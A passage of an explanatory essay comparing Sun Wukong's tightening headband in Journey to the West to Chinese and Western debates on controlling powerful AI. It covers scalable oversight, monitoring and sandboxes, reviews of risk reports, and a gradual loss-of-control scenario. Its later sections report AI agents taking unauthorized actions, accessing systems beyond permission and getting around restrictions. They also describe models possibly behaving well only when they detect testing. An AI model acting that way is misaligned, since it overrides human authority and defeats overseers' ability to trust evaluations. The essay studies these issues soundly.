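# Sun Wukong's golden headband as a Chinese metaphor for restraining powerful AI

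## The headband and its spell in Journey to the West

In *Journey to the West* (西游记), a sixteenth-century Chinese novel, Sun Wukong, the Monkey King, wears a magical golden headband (紧箍, *jingu*; some translations say "fillet"). The metal ring restrains him by tightening painfully when Tang Sanzang, the monk he serves, recites a secret formula called the tightening spell (紧箍咒, *jinguzhou*). In modern Chinese, "tightening spell" is an everyday phrase for any binding restriction, and people in China now apply it to artificial intelligence. The phrase leaves out most of the story, including who knows the spell and why he needs it.

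A Nanjing publisher printed the hundred-chapter novel in 1592 without an author's name. Many editions credit Wu Cheng'en, a minor official and poet who died around 1582. In *The Monkey and the Monk*, the translator Yu (2006) supports the case for Wu with a local gazetteer of the 1620s, which lists a work of the same title under his name, and with his reputation for comic writing and taste for the uncanny. But nobody knows what kind of work the gazetteer entry refers to, and scholars in Japan and Europe have repeatedly questioned the attribution.

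The plot draws on a real journey. The monk Xuanzang left China for India on his own initiative in 627, defying an imperial ban on crossing the western frontier. He came back in 644 with Buddhist scriptures and spent his last twenty years translating them. In the novel, the Buddha wants China to have the scriptures, and the emperor sends the monk, here called Tang Sanzang (Tripitaka in many translations), to fetch them. The bodhisattva Guanyin, a Buddhist figure of mercy, supervises the journey and recruits the monk's companions: a monkey, a pig, a reformed man-eater and a dragon who serves as his horse.

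The first seven chapters are mostly about Sun Wukong, a monkey who hatches from a stone. He learns magic and the secret of immortality from a hermit, bullies the Dragon Kings into giving him an iron staff and a suit of armor, and strikes his own name from the underworld's register of the dead. Heaven tries to keep him quiet with an official post in the stables. He then calls himself Great Sage, Equal to Heaven, steals the gods' peaches and elixir of immortality, and fights the armies that come to arrest him. Heaven captures him once, but he breaks out of the furnace meant to destroy him. The Buddha finally traps him under a mountain for more than five hundred years.

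He is still there in chapter 8, when Guanyin passes by on her way to find a monk for the pilgrimage. He begs for mercy. She answers that he may turn violent again if she frees him. He replies that he has repented and is willing to follow the monk as a disciple, and she takes his word for it.

In chapter 14, Tang Sanzang peels the Buddha's seal off the mountaintop and Sun Wukong bursts out. The next few scenes, in the English text of 5000yan's *Chapter 14*, show how much more powerful the disciple is than his master. Sun Wukong kills a tiger with one blow while the monk falls off his horse in fright. Robbers hack at Sun Wukong's head seventy or eighty times and he feels nothing. The monk has to travel on horseback and on foot to the Buddha's temple, which is 108,000 *li* away (a *li* is roughly half a kilometer), exactly the distance Sun Wukong covers in a single somersault.

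The monk Tang Sanzang needs a guardian too strong for him to overpower, because a weaker one would be no use against the demons along the road. The literary scholar 謝 (Hsieh, 2008) points out in *《西遊記》修心歷程詮釋* that most of the male demons want to eat him so that they can live forever, and the female ones want to marry him.

Soon afterward, six robbers block the road, and Sun Wukong beats them to death and takes their clothes and money. Tang Sanzang protests that no court would have executed them for robbery, and that Sun Wukong was skilled enough to drive them off instead. The scolding angers Sun Wukong, who announces that he is leaving and disappears into the eastern sky. Tang Sanzang has no means of controlling him other than scolding.

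### Three bands and three spells

The Buddha has already prepared for this in chapter 8, when he gives Guanyin five objects to take east. Two of them, a cassock and a nine-ringed staff, are meant to protect the pilgrim. The other three are metal bands that look alike but each have their own spell.

*The Origin of Sun Wukong's Golden Headband* (2017), an essay on the website Journey to the West Research, reproduces the Buddha's instructions to Guanyin in Chinese and in Yu's translation. If she meets a powerful monster, she must first try to persuade him to reform and follow the pilgrim. If he refuses, she may put a band on his head, where it will take root as soon as it touches the flesh. The matching spell will then make his head swell and ache until he thinks "his brains are bursting". The Buddha expects the pain to bring the monster into the faith.

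After the quarrel over the robbers, Guanyin appears to Tang Sanzang as an old woman carrying a robe and a cap with one of the bands inside it, and teaches him the band's spell. Journey to the West Research's *The Tightening Spell of Sun Wukong's Golden Headband* quotes her directions. Tang Sanzang is to memorize the words in secret, never let anyone else learn them, and recite them silently if Sun Wukong comes back and disobeys again.

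Sun Wukong returns, and Tang Sanzang tricks him into putting on the cap. Tang Sanzang then tries reciting the spell. Sun Wukong rolls on the ground in pain and tears the cap to pieces. Afraid that he will snap the band as well, Tang Sanzang stops reciting, and the pain stops. Sun Wukong feels his head and finds something like a thin gold wire, which he can neither pull off nor break. He shrinks his iron staff to the size of a needle, works it under the band and tries to pry it loose. Tang Sanzang starts reciting again, and the pain returns. Sun Wukong soon promises to behave and to protect his master on the road.

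The band takes away none of Sun Wukong's powers. It affects him only while the spell is recited, and the rest of the time he is as strong and fast as before. This makes it more useful to the pilgrimage than the mountain that held him for five centuries, because he could not fight demons while trapped under it.

Often the monk does not need to recite the spell. In chapter 16 he only asks whether Sun Wukong has forgotten about his headache. In chapter 56, after Sun Wukong kills another gang of bandits, the monk recites the spell as a punishment. The novel never gives the words. Journey to the West Research suggests a reason within the plot: very few things in the novel's universe can control Sun Wukong, and any villain who learned the spell could disable the monk's bodyguard and end the journey.

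Guanyin keeps the other two bands for herself. The three have nearly identical names in Chinese, *jin* in three different tones, meaning "tight" (紧), "prohibiting" (禁) and "golden" (金). Sun Wukong wears the tight one. In chapter 17 Guanyin throws the prohibiting band onto the head of a black bear demon, who has stolen the monk's cassock, and recites its spell until he submits. She takes him home to guard the back of her mountain. At the end of chapter 42 she uses the golden band on Red Boy, a fire-breathing child demon. It divides into five rings, one for his head and one for each wrist and ankle, and he becomes her attendant.

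In both cases a dangerous enemy becomes a servant, as Sun Wukong does. Guanyin recites the spells for the bear and the boy herself. She can defeat both without the bands, so she uses the spells to make her victories last. Sun Wukong's spell is the only one of the three that she gives to someone weaker than the wearer, since Tang Sanzang could never defeat him.

### Where the headband came from

The headband is older than the novel. Journey to the West Research describes a thirteenth-century stone relief of a monkey-headed warrior with a band across his forehead, on a temple pagoda in Quanzhou, on China's southeast coast. Many scholars take the warrior for an early Sun Wukong. A cave mural from around 1200 in Gansu, in the northwest, shows Xuanzang praying to Guanyin from a riverbank while a monkey in a plain circlet looks after the horse. Neither image shows whether the band could hurt its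 wearer.

A thirteenth-century prose version of the story has no headband, and hardly needs one, since the monkey seeks out the monk and offers his protection. A band that tightens appears by the early fifteenth century, at least 150 years before the 1592 printing, in a stage play that Journey to the West Research's *Interesting Facts about the Monkey King* summarizes. In the play, Sun Wukong tries to have sex with a young woman in the Kingdom of Women, but the band contracts and he has to give up.

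Scholars agree less about where the ring itself comes from. Wang Tuancheng has proposed that it combines the metal collars of slaves in the Han dynasty (206 BCE to 220 CE) with an episode in which the historical Xuanzang won a debate against a man who had staked his head on it, and took him on as a servant. The essay on the headband's origin reasonably rejects this, since Wang offers no evidence that such collars were still in use four or five centuries later and doesn't explain how a collar moved up to the head. Victor Mair, a scholar of Chinese literature, instead compares the Quanzhou relief with images of Andira, a monkey who guards Guanyin's Indian counterpart, and traces those images to the Hindu monkey god Hanuman.

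The essay itself proposes that the headband came from a ritual ornament in Esoteric Buddhism, a branch of the religion that works through initiation, mantras and elaborate ritual. One of its Indian texts, the eighth-century *Hevajra Tantra*, prescribes what an ascetic must wear to worship a wrathful deity named Heruka, including a circlet for the head, earrings, a necklace, bracelets and a tiger skin. The circlet stands for Akshobhya, the "Immovable" Buddha, who vowed to reach enlightenment through moral discipline. On this theory, the headband began as a reminder to its wearer to control his speech and actions. An Indian monk translated the text into Chinese in 1055, and Tibetan teachers initiated members of the Mongol royal family into its practices two centuries later.

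Some of these links are stronger than others. The Quanzhou figure wears earrings, a necklace and bangles as well as the band, which fits the tantra's list fairly well, but the monkey in the mural has only the band. The Chinese translation never gained much of a following among Chinese Buddhists, so the essay's argument depends on painters and monks having known the tradition by other routes. An ascetic's circlet causes no pain, and he puts it on himself. Even if the theory is right, it explains the ring and its association with moral restraint but not the spell, which someone else would have added.

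The headband's association with restraint lasted. In Chinese opera, warrior monks wear a band called a *jiegu* over their long hair to show that they have taken a vow of abstinence.

### The monkey of the mind

When Guanyin teaches Tang Sanzang the tightening spell, she gives it a second name, 定心真言 (*dingxin zhenyan*). Yu translates this as "True Words for Controlling the Mind", while the English text on 5000yan has "Calming" in place of "Controlling". The verb *ding* means to settle or steady, and Chinese Buddhists also use it for meditative concentration. The name makes more sense for a spell that causes headaches if Sun Wukong himself represents a mind that needs steadying.

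Many readers have taken Sun Wukong as a symbol of the mind. "Monkey of the mind" (心猿, *xinyuan*) is a Buddhist expression for restless thought, which jumps from one object to the next and keeps people from enlightenment. The novel's chapter titles use it as a name for him. In Yu's translation, the title of chapter 7, in which the Buddha traps him, ends with "Mind Monkey is stilled", and the title of the chapter with the headband opens with "Mind Monkey returns to the Right". In this reading, the headband stands for the discipline that keeps a person's own mind in order.

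This interpretation is almost as old as the printed book. Xie Zhaozhe, a late Ming writer, read the monkey as the spirit of the mind and the pig as the galloping of the will. He wrote that nothing in heaven or on earth can hold the monkey at first, but a single tightening spell then tames him for life. Xie thought the whole novel was a parable about recovering a mind that has strayed, an idea that goes back to the Confucian philosopher Mencius.

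Hsieh divides Sun Wukong's career into four stages and places the headband in the third, where outside force corrects his misconduct. By the fourth stage he has internalized the discipline and no longer needs an external device. Hsieh uses this to explain why the band is gone once Sun Wukong becomes a Buddha in chapter 100. Yu mentions a more radical possibility, that the travelers are different aspects of a single personality. In that case monk and monkey are one person, and the spell is an act of self-command.

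Not everyone accepts that the book has a hidden meaning. Hu Shi, the scholar and diplomat who wrote the preface to Arthur Waley's popular English abridgment, thought it was only a work of humor, satire and "profound nonsense", and was glad to be rid of the religious commentators. Lu Xun, the best-known Chinese writer of the early twentieth century, also believed the author had written it for fun, though he added that anyone who insisted on a moral would find Xie's few lines sufficient. Yu, who spent thirteen years studying and translating the novel, considers it one of the world's finest allegories and sees no conflict between the allegory and the jokes. Hu Shi's view makes the chapter titles hard to explain, but the titles do not show that every episode has a second meaning.

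The allegory also fits the plot badly where the headband first appears. The six robbers of chapter 14, with names such as Eye That Sees and Delights and Ear That Hears and Angers, represent the senses, which rob a person of calm. A mind that kills them has made a great advance in the allegory, but in the plot Sun Wukong has committed a massacre. The monk condemns it, and the headband follows within a few pages. Hsieh notes the irony and concludes that Sun Wukong is spiritually well ahead of his master. In chapter 43, Sun Wukong even lectures the monk for still fearing demons, enjoying his food and starting at every noise, and says the monk himself keeps inviting the six robbers back.

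## How Chinese media, officials and researchers apply the image to AI

Modern Chinese usage conflates the headband and the spell. The usual phrase for imposing a restriction is to "put on the tightening spell" (戴上紧箍咒), which applies the verb for putting on a hat or glasses to the spell instead of the headband.

People use the idiom both to call for limits they think are necessary and to call for lifting limits they find burdensome (摘掉紧箍咒, "take off the spell").

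A Hong Kong magistrate used it in the first way on September 21, 2017, after sentencing two student leaders over a siege. The University of Hong Kong's bilingual glossary entry *curse of restraint 緊箍咒* gives the remark in Chinese and in a newspaper's English version. In Chinese, the magistrate says that being a university student is not only a halo but also a tightening spell. The Chinese word for halo (光環) literally means a ring of light, so the remark pairs a ring of prestige with a ring of restraint. The newspaper's version, "not a glory, but a curse of restraint", omits the ring imagery and the magistrate's concession that student status is an honor. In this example, the students' own position is supposed to hold them back, without anyone reciting a spell.

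People can also use the image in the opposite way, to complain about red tape. For instance, a property developer who resents a city's cap on how many apartments a family may buy could ask officials to take the spell off.

Applied to AI, the first phrase becomes 给AI戴上紧箍咒, "put the tightening spell on AI". A Chinese reader would understand it at once, but it doesn't specify what the band is or who wears it. If the band is a law that makes companies label AI-generated videos, the companies wear it, and fines correspond to the pain. If it is a filter that blocks some of a model's answers, the model wears it.

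How widely people apply the image to AI is much less certain. The magistrate's remark has a speaker, a date and exact words. Calling the headband a common Chinese image for controlling AI would require several such quotations about AI from officials, executives, scientists or the press, and those are missing. The idiom's popularity is not enough to show even that people in China apply it to AI at all. Other images are easier to document.

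### Brakes and a fast car

On November 16, 2026, the overseas edition of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, published a commentary on whether people's ability to control AI was keeping up with AI's ability to solve problems. *管住AI解决问题的能力* (刘 [Liu], 2026) starts with that month's online shopping festival, where livestream hosts had begun selling tokens, the units of text that AI models process and companies charge for. By the middle of the year, more than 700 million people in China, over half the population, were using generative AI.

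Liu borrows the main image from Martin Hellman, an American cryptographer and Turing Award winner, who compares humanity to a newly licensed driver who has got hold of a 500-horsepower sports car. For Liu, the frightening part is that the driver accelerates without ever having practiced braking.

A car has no plans of its own, so the danger in this comparison comes from the driver. Sun Wukong, by contrast, walks off in a temper when his master scolds him. Liu's examples fit the car better than the monkey because they involve people misusing AI. In one, criminals generated moving images of faces to get past a platform's identity check. In another, someone might clone a reader's face and voice.

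Liu writes in the commentary that AI is a good thing but can do considerable damage if someone "recites the scripture wrongly" (念错了经). The phrase echoes a Chinese saying about a crooked-mouthed monk who garbles good scripture. It is unrelated to the headband, and Liu never mentions Sun Wukong.

The commentary also helps explain why the tightening spell can be welcome or unwelcome. Liu warns that blanket rules and after-the-fact punishment easily lead to a familiar trap, 一管就死、一放就乱 ("regulate something and it dies, let it go and there is chaos"). An official in that trap would keep imposing the spell and lifting it.

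Liu proposes matching the rules to the use. Risky applications in medicine and finance would face mandatory registration and testing, while developers of low-risk ones could mostly test their own products and rely on industry self-discipline. Regulators would also let companies try out new products under supervision, audit algorithms, and build safety requirements into design and development instead of waiting for something to go wrong. The brake is therefore a fairly loose metaphor, since much of this work would happen before a product is released.

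The business news outlet Yicai applies the brake image to a more extreme danger. 第一财经's *【今晚播出】AI狂飙，如何踩住“刹车”？* (2026), an August notice for a television program on how to brake AI as it races ahead, raises the possibility that AI could cross a critical line and evolve on its own until humans can neither understand it nor intervene. The notice contrasts this with nuclear weapons, whose consequences people know clearly, and adds that countries are still far from acting together on AI. The brake image fits this scenario poorly because braking requires that humans can still intervene.

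### The language of losing control

The Chinese policy term for AI systems acting outside human direction is 失控 (*shikong*), "loss of control". It is also the ordinary word for a car skidding off the road, which may be one reason people so readily use driving metaphors for AI.

Discussion of how to restrain AI often uses no metaphor. In March 2026, for example, the state-run newspaper China Daily published an interview with Wu Hequan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, about the risks of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The interview was headlined *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026).

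On August 4, 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorized actions by agents running on models from Anthropic and OpenAI during controlled cybersecurity tests. The tests caused no known harm, but Dong (2026), a researcher at Tsinghua University, takes them as evidence in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* of how hard it is to keep increasingly capable systems under control. Dong credits China's leader, Xi Jinping, with having framed the issue more broadly in his speech at the opening of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on July 17.

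The agents in those tests are closer to Sun Wukong than Liu's sports car is, because they took actions that nobody had authorized.

### Cages, Chernobyl and a flywheel

The cage is an older image in Chinese regulation. Xi popularized it in 2013 when he called for power to be shut in a cage of institutions, meaning that rules should bind officials. When China issued rules for recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what people see online, commentary in January 2022 described them as putting algorithms into a regulatory "cage" (笼子). Like the tightening spell in the idiom's approving sense, the cage here means a restraint that the speaker supports.

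Li (2025) uses the cage in a different sense in *Caging AI*, an essay in the *Journal of Computer Science and Technology*. There it stands for an inquiry into the boundaries of AI, in the spirit of the philosopher of science Karl Popper. Li wants to prevent misuse and to keep society from falling for misleading commercial claims. The essay covers AI consciousness, jobs and education, and mixes speculation with mathematical proof. Part of Li's cage is therefore knowledge of what AI can and cannot do, whereas the headband does not show the limits of Sun Wukong's abilities.

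In *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, 翁 (Weng, 2025), a legal researcher and doctoral student at the Communist Party's Central Party School, proposes a disaster, a "Chernobyl accident", rather than a device as the metaphor for AI risk. Weng criticizes earlier research for treating AI like any other social risk, and argues that researchers have studied how a harm unfolds and what results but paid too little attention to who or what creates the risk and to its effects on the future.

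Weng proposes three measures. The first is transparency about algorithms, data and people's interactions with machines, so that investigators can establish who was responsible for an accident. The second is prevention, through safety thresholds, worst-case planning and fault-tolerant backup systems. The third is to stop harm from passing to later generations, including energy consumption, damage to the social fabric and what the paper calls "ethical debt". Chernobyl suits this argument because the damage outlasted the accident. In chapter 56, Tang Sanzang recites the spell only after the bandits are dead, which would be far too late for an accident on Chernobyl's scale.

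The mildest image comes from a state research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2026). Its January policy report on AI safety, *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书*, describes the industry as a "development flywheel" (发展飞轮), in which innovation leads to new applications and the applications encourage more innovation. The institute wants a "safety kernel" (安全内核) inside the flywheel, and says the industry can achieve high-quality, sustainable growth only with one. Unlike Liu's brake, which slows the car, the kernel is supposed to keep the flywheel turning. The institute admits that adding one is difficult because AI risks take more varied forms than those of traditional cybersecurity, testing for them is harder, and existing management methods fit them poorly.

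## What the spell shows about control

The headband is in one way a better metaphor for AI control than the brake or the cage, because its wearer has to stay stronger than the person giving the orders. Developers of AI agents similarly want a system that can write software or find security flaws better than they can, but that stops when they tell it to. The system therefore must not be able to switch off whatever stops it.

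The metaphor fits less well once the pilgrims are on the road. Tang Sanzang alone decides when to recite the spell, based on what he sees or what his other disciples tell him. This arrangement goes wrong in four episodes, each time for a different reason.

### A demon the monk cannot recognize

In chapter 27, the White Bone Spirit, a demon who wants to eat the monk, approaches him disguised as a village girl carrying food. Sun Wukong comes back from picking peaches, recognizes her and strikes. She slips away and leaves a false corpse, so the monk believes he has watched his disciple murder a girl. Journey to the West Research's *How Many Humans Does Sun Wukong Kill in Journey to the West?* quotes Sun Wukong's protest that "you would have fallen into her trap", but the monk keeps insisting that she was a good person and recites the spell.

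The demon returns as the girl's elderly mother and then as her father. Sun Wukong strikes both times, and the third attack kills the demon and leaves a skeleton. The monk nearly accepts that the victim was a demon, until Zhu Bajie (Pigsy in many translations) suggests that Sun Wukong has transformed the body to avoid punishment. The monk recites the spell again and banishes Sun Wukong, still believing that he may have killed a whole family.

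Sun Wukong is right every time. His ordeal in Heaven's furnace gave him eyes that see through disguises, and he says he used the same trick to catch people to eat when he was a demon. The monk, who has ordinary eyes, has complete control over the punishment but cannot tell whether Sun Wukong deserves it.

Tang Sanzang has reason to doubt Sun Wukong, who can turn one thing into another, has killed people before, and could have faked every piece of evidence in his favor. His evidence becomes less convincing as his powers grow. People who supervise AI face the same difficulty when a model produces a proof or a program too long for them to check, because they can't confirm that it is correct by asking the model. Scalable oversight is AI researchers' term for the general problem of supervising systems whose work the supervisors cannot judge for themselves.

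A more painful spell would not help the monk recognise the demon, and might do harm. Developers train AI models partly on people's ratings, so a model that is marked down whenever a correct answer looks wrong to the reviewer will learn to give answers that look right. Sun Wukong doesn't adapt in this way. He thinks about the coming headache before his third blow and strikes the demon anyway, whereas a more obedient bodyguard would have let it take the monk.

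The banishment also leaves Sun Wukong unsupervised. He goes home and finds more than half of his 47,000 monkey subjects dead. By Journey to the West Research's count, he then kills over a thousand hunters, far more people than the monk ever punishes him for killing.

### Pigsy borrows the spell

In chapters 38 and 39, set in the Black Rooster kingdom, a demon has drowned the king and taken his shape and his throne. Sun Wukong needs the body, so he sends Pigsy down a well to fetch a "treasure", which turns out to be the drowned king, preserved by a magic pearl, as Journey to the West Research's *How to Resurrect the Tang Monk if He is Killed* recounts. Pigsy resents having to carry a corpse, so in revenge he tells the monk that Sun Wukong can bring the king back to life and that the spell will make him do it. The monk starts reciting the spell, and Sun Wukong has to go to Heaven for a pill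 that revives the king.

Sun Wukong has not disobeyed anyone. One reader, commenting on Journey to the West Research's essay about the spell, complains that he "DID NOTHING WRONG". The monk is using the spell to make him carry out an errand. Pigsy, who does not know the spell, chose the errand, and it is a good one, at least for the king.

Other people can influence whoever has the power to shut down or redirect an AI system. A manager can come under pressure to keep a profitable product running, and an official can believe a false report about a competitor's product. Independence is a partial answer. In *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV on AI systems that overstep their limits, the Tsinghua University researcher Sun Chenghao argues that outside evaluators of high-risk systems need confidential access to the necessary information and no ties to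 the company that could sway their judgment. Zeng Yi, an AI professor at Renmin University, wants neutral bodies between governments and companies. Pigsy lacks this independence because he has a grudge against Wukong. But independence removes only one reason for bad advice, since an honest adviser can still be wrong.

The spell proves useful in the same story, when the demon turns himself into an exact copy of Tang Sanzang and Sun Wukong cannot tell which monk to hit. Pigsy solves the problem by having both monks recite the spell while Sun Wukong endures the headache. Only the Buddha, Guanyin and the real monk know the words, so the demon can't recite them and just mumbles.

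The spell works here as a password because the monk has obeyed Guanyin's order to keep it secret. A password can confirm who is giving a command, but not whether someone has misled that person. The monk who passes this test had just used the spell to torture Sun Wukong because he believed Pigsy.

### After the bandits are dead

In chapter 56, Sun Wukong kills two leaders of a bandit gang that has seized Tang Sanzang. The monk is horrified but does not use the spell. When the rest of the gang come after them, Sun Wukong beats many of them to death. He cuts off the head of one, the son of an old man who had sheltered the pilgrims overnight, and carries it to the monk, who only then recites the spell.

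By the time he fights the bandits, Sun Wukong has worn the band for years and knows what the spell feels like. In chapter 25 of Yu's translation, he calls it "the magic trick designed to give me a hard time". But the threat of the spell works only if he remembers it before he swings the staff, and the spell itself can interrupt him only if the monk knows what Sun Wukong is doing at the time. Neither condition is met in the fight with the bandits.

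AI agents widen this gap because they can act faster than anyone can follow, and the people they affect may not find out for months. According to CCTV, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had entered a government health insurance statistics site without authorization in June and opened non-public files. OpenAI did not notify the Australian side until September 10, when it wrote to a public mailbox.

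Regulators can instead put the check before the action. Version 3.0 of the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which China's national cybersecurity standards committee published on September 14, calls for giving agents only the permissions that a task needs. It also calls for mandatory human approval at key decision points, which for Sun Wukong would mean asking before he hit anyone.

Developers also use both kinds of check. The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report*, which assesses the dangers of the company's own models, distinguishes asynchronous monitoring, which examines a model's activity without delaying it, from interventions that can block an action, such as sandboxes (closed environments that keep a model away from other systems) and reviews of code changes. The report also rightly assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately, since finding out afterward is of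 little use if nobody can undo the damage.

Asking first has drawbacks. A bodyguard who waits for permission may be too late to stop a tiger. A person who has to approve hundreds of requests a day may start approving them without reading them.

### Two monkeys with the same headache

The monk banishes Sun Wukong again for killing the bandits. Soon a second Sun Wukong turns up, knocks the monk unconscious and steals the luggage. The spell doesn't protect the monk from this because he can't recite it while unconscious.

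In chapter 58, the real Sun Wukong and the impostor fight their way across the universe, looking for someone who can tell them apart. Guanyin has her attendants hold one each while she secretly recites the spell. Both clutch their heads and beg her to stop. Heaven's demon-revealing mirror shows two identical monkeys, and when Tang Sanzang tries the spell himself, both cry out. In the underworld, a magical beast called Diting, who can identify any creature by listening, works out which is the impostor but will not say in front of him, because nobody there is strong enough to hold him. Finally, the Buddha identifies the impostor as a six-eared macaque and traps him under an alms bowl.

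The novel does not explain whether the impostor is really in pain. This makes no difference to the test, because Guanyin can observe only his reaction, and he reacts correctly. Unlike the demon in the Black Rooster kingdom, who failed because he lacked a piece of information, the macaque knows what he needs to know to pass.

Framework 3.0 offers a practical solution to part of this problem. It would give every AI agent a unique identity and matching credentials, which Zeng says would let investigators trace which agents took part in an incident. But the credentials wouldn't show whether an agent should be trusted. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test can get the same test results as one that always behaves well. Anthropic acknowledges in the limitations of its assessment that its models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes.

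Tang Sanzang could punish without knowing the truth. Diting's silence is a separate problem, since Diting knows the truth but cannot enforce it. An evaluator who finds a dangerous flaw but cannot stop a release is in the same position.

The chapter also has an allegorical reading. In Volume 3 of Yu's complete translation, *The Journey to the West, Revised Edition*, its title begins "Two Minds cause disorder in the great cosmos". If the impostor is the other half of Sun Wukong's own divided mind, it makes sense that the spell hurts both. This reading applies surprisingly well to what Anthropic's report calls "context-dependent misalignment", in which a model pursues the wrong goals in some situations and not in others. Identifying the right model would not help in that case because, like the two monkeys in this reading, the good model and the bad one are the same.

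### A band without magic

In all these episodes the band works perfectly, and the Buddha's magic holds however strong the wearer is. The failures come from the monk's eyesight, his advisers, information that reaches him late and the impostor's disguise.

No known AI safeguard comes with that guarantee. People design sandboxes, monitors and filters, and a more capable system may find flaws in them that a weaker one would miss. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent got around its restrictions during a cybersecurity exercise and broke into another company's systems without any human telling it to. Zeng thinks that strong enough guardrails and outside regulation would prevent the great majority of such cases. Even if he is right, some would still occur, so these measures would offer less certainty than the Buddha promises Guanyin.

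The evaluation group METR reached a similar conclusion about Anthropic's models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

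Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers say they made only minor changes after the company's feedback and kept their conclusions.

This is nearly the reverse of the headband. Tang Sanzang can travel safely with a very powerful companion because the restraint is certain to work. If METR is right, Anthropic's models were low-risk mainly because they were not yet powerful enough to be dangerous, and that reason will stop applying as the models improve. Anthropic's own argument also depends heavily on trouble being unlikely. In its report, Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models are severely misaligned in every setting without anyone having noticed. If they were, it considers it only "somewhat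 likely" that its safeguards would mitigate a catastrophe.

### What the story has no room for

The novel has only one Sun Wukong. He can make copies of himself from his hairs, but he calls them back after the fight, and a single impostor is enough to baffle Heaven. A popular AI model runs as many copies at once, for customers who want different things from it. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone with suitable computers can run a copy, and no one can control all the copies as the spell controls Sun Wukong.

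The story also has only one pilgrimage. The Buddha sponsors it and outranks everyone on it, so nobody gains by leaving off the headband to outpace a rival. AI developers and their governments do compete. Xiao Qian, who works on international AI governance at Tsinghua, told CCTV that safety may get less than a tenth of total investment if everyone believes they are in a race. She compares this to the security dilemma in international relations, in which each state's efforts to protect itself leave all of them less safe. A United Nations scientific panel said in September that AI accidents can spread across companies and borders, and that no single institution or country can identify and deal with every risk.

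People can also lose control of AI without it disobeying them. Feng Ji, producer of the hit video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, argues this in the November 2026 essay *后AI时代最重要的问题*, which compares AI to a parasite rather than to the Monkey King. Feng (2026) proposes that AI may have been gradually taking control of the world for four years, as a highly evolved parasite would. Instead of killing its host like a clumsier parasite, it alters what the host finds rewarding, so that the host feeds it willingly.

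At first, AI lets programmers sleep more and saves managers money. Then competition makes it compulsory, because a firm whose rivals work twice as fast at half the price has no real choice. Even someone who wants to stop an evil AI ends up investing heavily in a stronger good one. The AI never seizes control. People still sign the decisions, but only after the AI has selected the information and drawn up the options. By the time power grids, finance and ordinary livelihoods depend on it, people can't shut it down without cutting off what they need to survive.

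Feng presents this as a deliberately outrageous theory that came up over a meal with a colleague, and admits to having had an AI condense the passage. It is speculation, and the comparison to a parasite wrongly implies that AI needs a strategy for dependence to develop. Firms that adopt a useful tool because their competitors have can become unable to give it up, whatever the tool is like.

The tightening spell is useless against this kind of loss of control, since there is no moment of rebellion at which to recite it. The novel does depict dependence, though. After the White Bone Spirit episode, Tang Sanzang banishes Sun Wukong and is soon captured by another demon. His remaining disciples cannot defeat it, so Pigsy has to ask Sun Wukong to come back. Tang Sanzang can hurt Sun Wukong whenever he likes, but he cannot do without him, and that limits how far he can use his power. His need for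 a bodyguard ends once he has the scriptures, whereas the dependence in the economy Feng describes has no such endpoint.

Someone who calls for a tightening spell on AI could fairly reply that the phrase is an idiom meaning only that AI needs binding limits, just as "reining in" a company implies nothing about horses. They haven't promised that the limits will be infallible or that the regulator will be wise. Sun Chenghao supports limits on these terms, saying that no framework can guarantee that nothing will go wrong, and that governance can make dangerous actions rarer, catch deviations early and contain the damage. The four episodes don't undermine that position, but they do count against citing the monk's success with Sun Wukong as a reason to expect that people will be able to control an AI much more capable than themselves.

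## How the headband goes on and comes off

Sun Wukong agrees to join the pilgrimage more than once, but nobody ever asks him whether he will wear the headband.

After Sun Wukong storms off in the quarrel over the robbers, he visits the Dragon King of the Eastern Ocean for tea. A painting on the wall shows Zhang Liang, a Han dynasty statesman who in his youth fetched a rude old man's shoe three times without complaint and earned a book of strategy for it. The Dragon King tells Sun Wukong that if he will not take instruction, he will never be more than a demon with magic powers. Sun Wukong thinks this over, decides to go back, and is already on his way when Guanyin meets him and tells him to hurry.

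Sun Wukong finds Tang Sanzang sitting by the road. The monk doesn't believe that anyone could have gone to the ocean for tea so quickly, and reminds him that monks should not lie. He then sends Sun Wukong to get food from the luggage, where he notices the robe and cap. The monk says that he wore them as a child, and that whoever puts on the cap can recite scripture without learning it. Sun Wukong asks if he may have them.

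Guanyin tells the monk to give Sun Wukong the clothes, but the monk seems to make up the story about the cap himself. He also ignores her instruction to wait until Sun Wukong disobeys again, and starts reciting the spell as soon as the cap is on.

After failing to pry the band off, Sun Wukong promises to obey, but he doesn't mean it. He enlarges his staff and moves to strike his master, the monk, who recites the spell until Sun Wukong drops the staff and begs for mercy. When Sun Wukong hears that an old woman taught the monk the spell, he guesses that she was Guanyin and wants to beat her. The monk points out that she must know the spell too. Sun Wukong then kneels and promises to protect the monk for the whole journey.

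Sun Wukong confronts Guanyin in chapter 15, when she comes to deal with a dragon that has eaten the monk's horse. In W.J.F. Jenner's translation, he says he was content when she told him to help the monk, but he objects to the spell and to being tricked into wearing the hat. Guanyin replies that without this control he might rebel against Heaven again, and asks who would look after him if he got into the same trouble as before. She adds that without the band he would never be willing to enter the faith. She defends the band as protecting other people and as being for his own good, but she doesn't answer his charge that the monk tricked him.

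Later in the same conversation, Sun Wukong says the journey is too dangerous and refuses to go any further. Guanyin knows the spell and could use it, but she instead promises to rescue him herself if his situation is ever hopeless, and gives him three magic hairs that will turn into whatever he needs. Sun Wukong then continues the journey.

### What he agreed to

Agreeing to the journey is different from agreeing to the band, and both are different from obeying because of pain.

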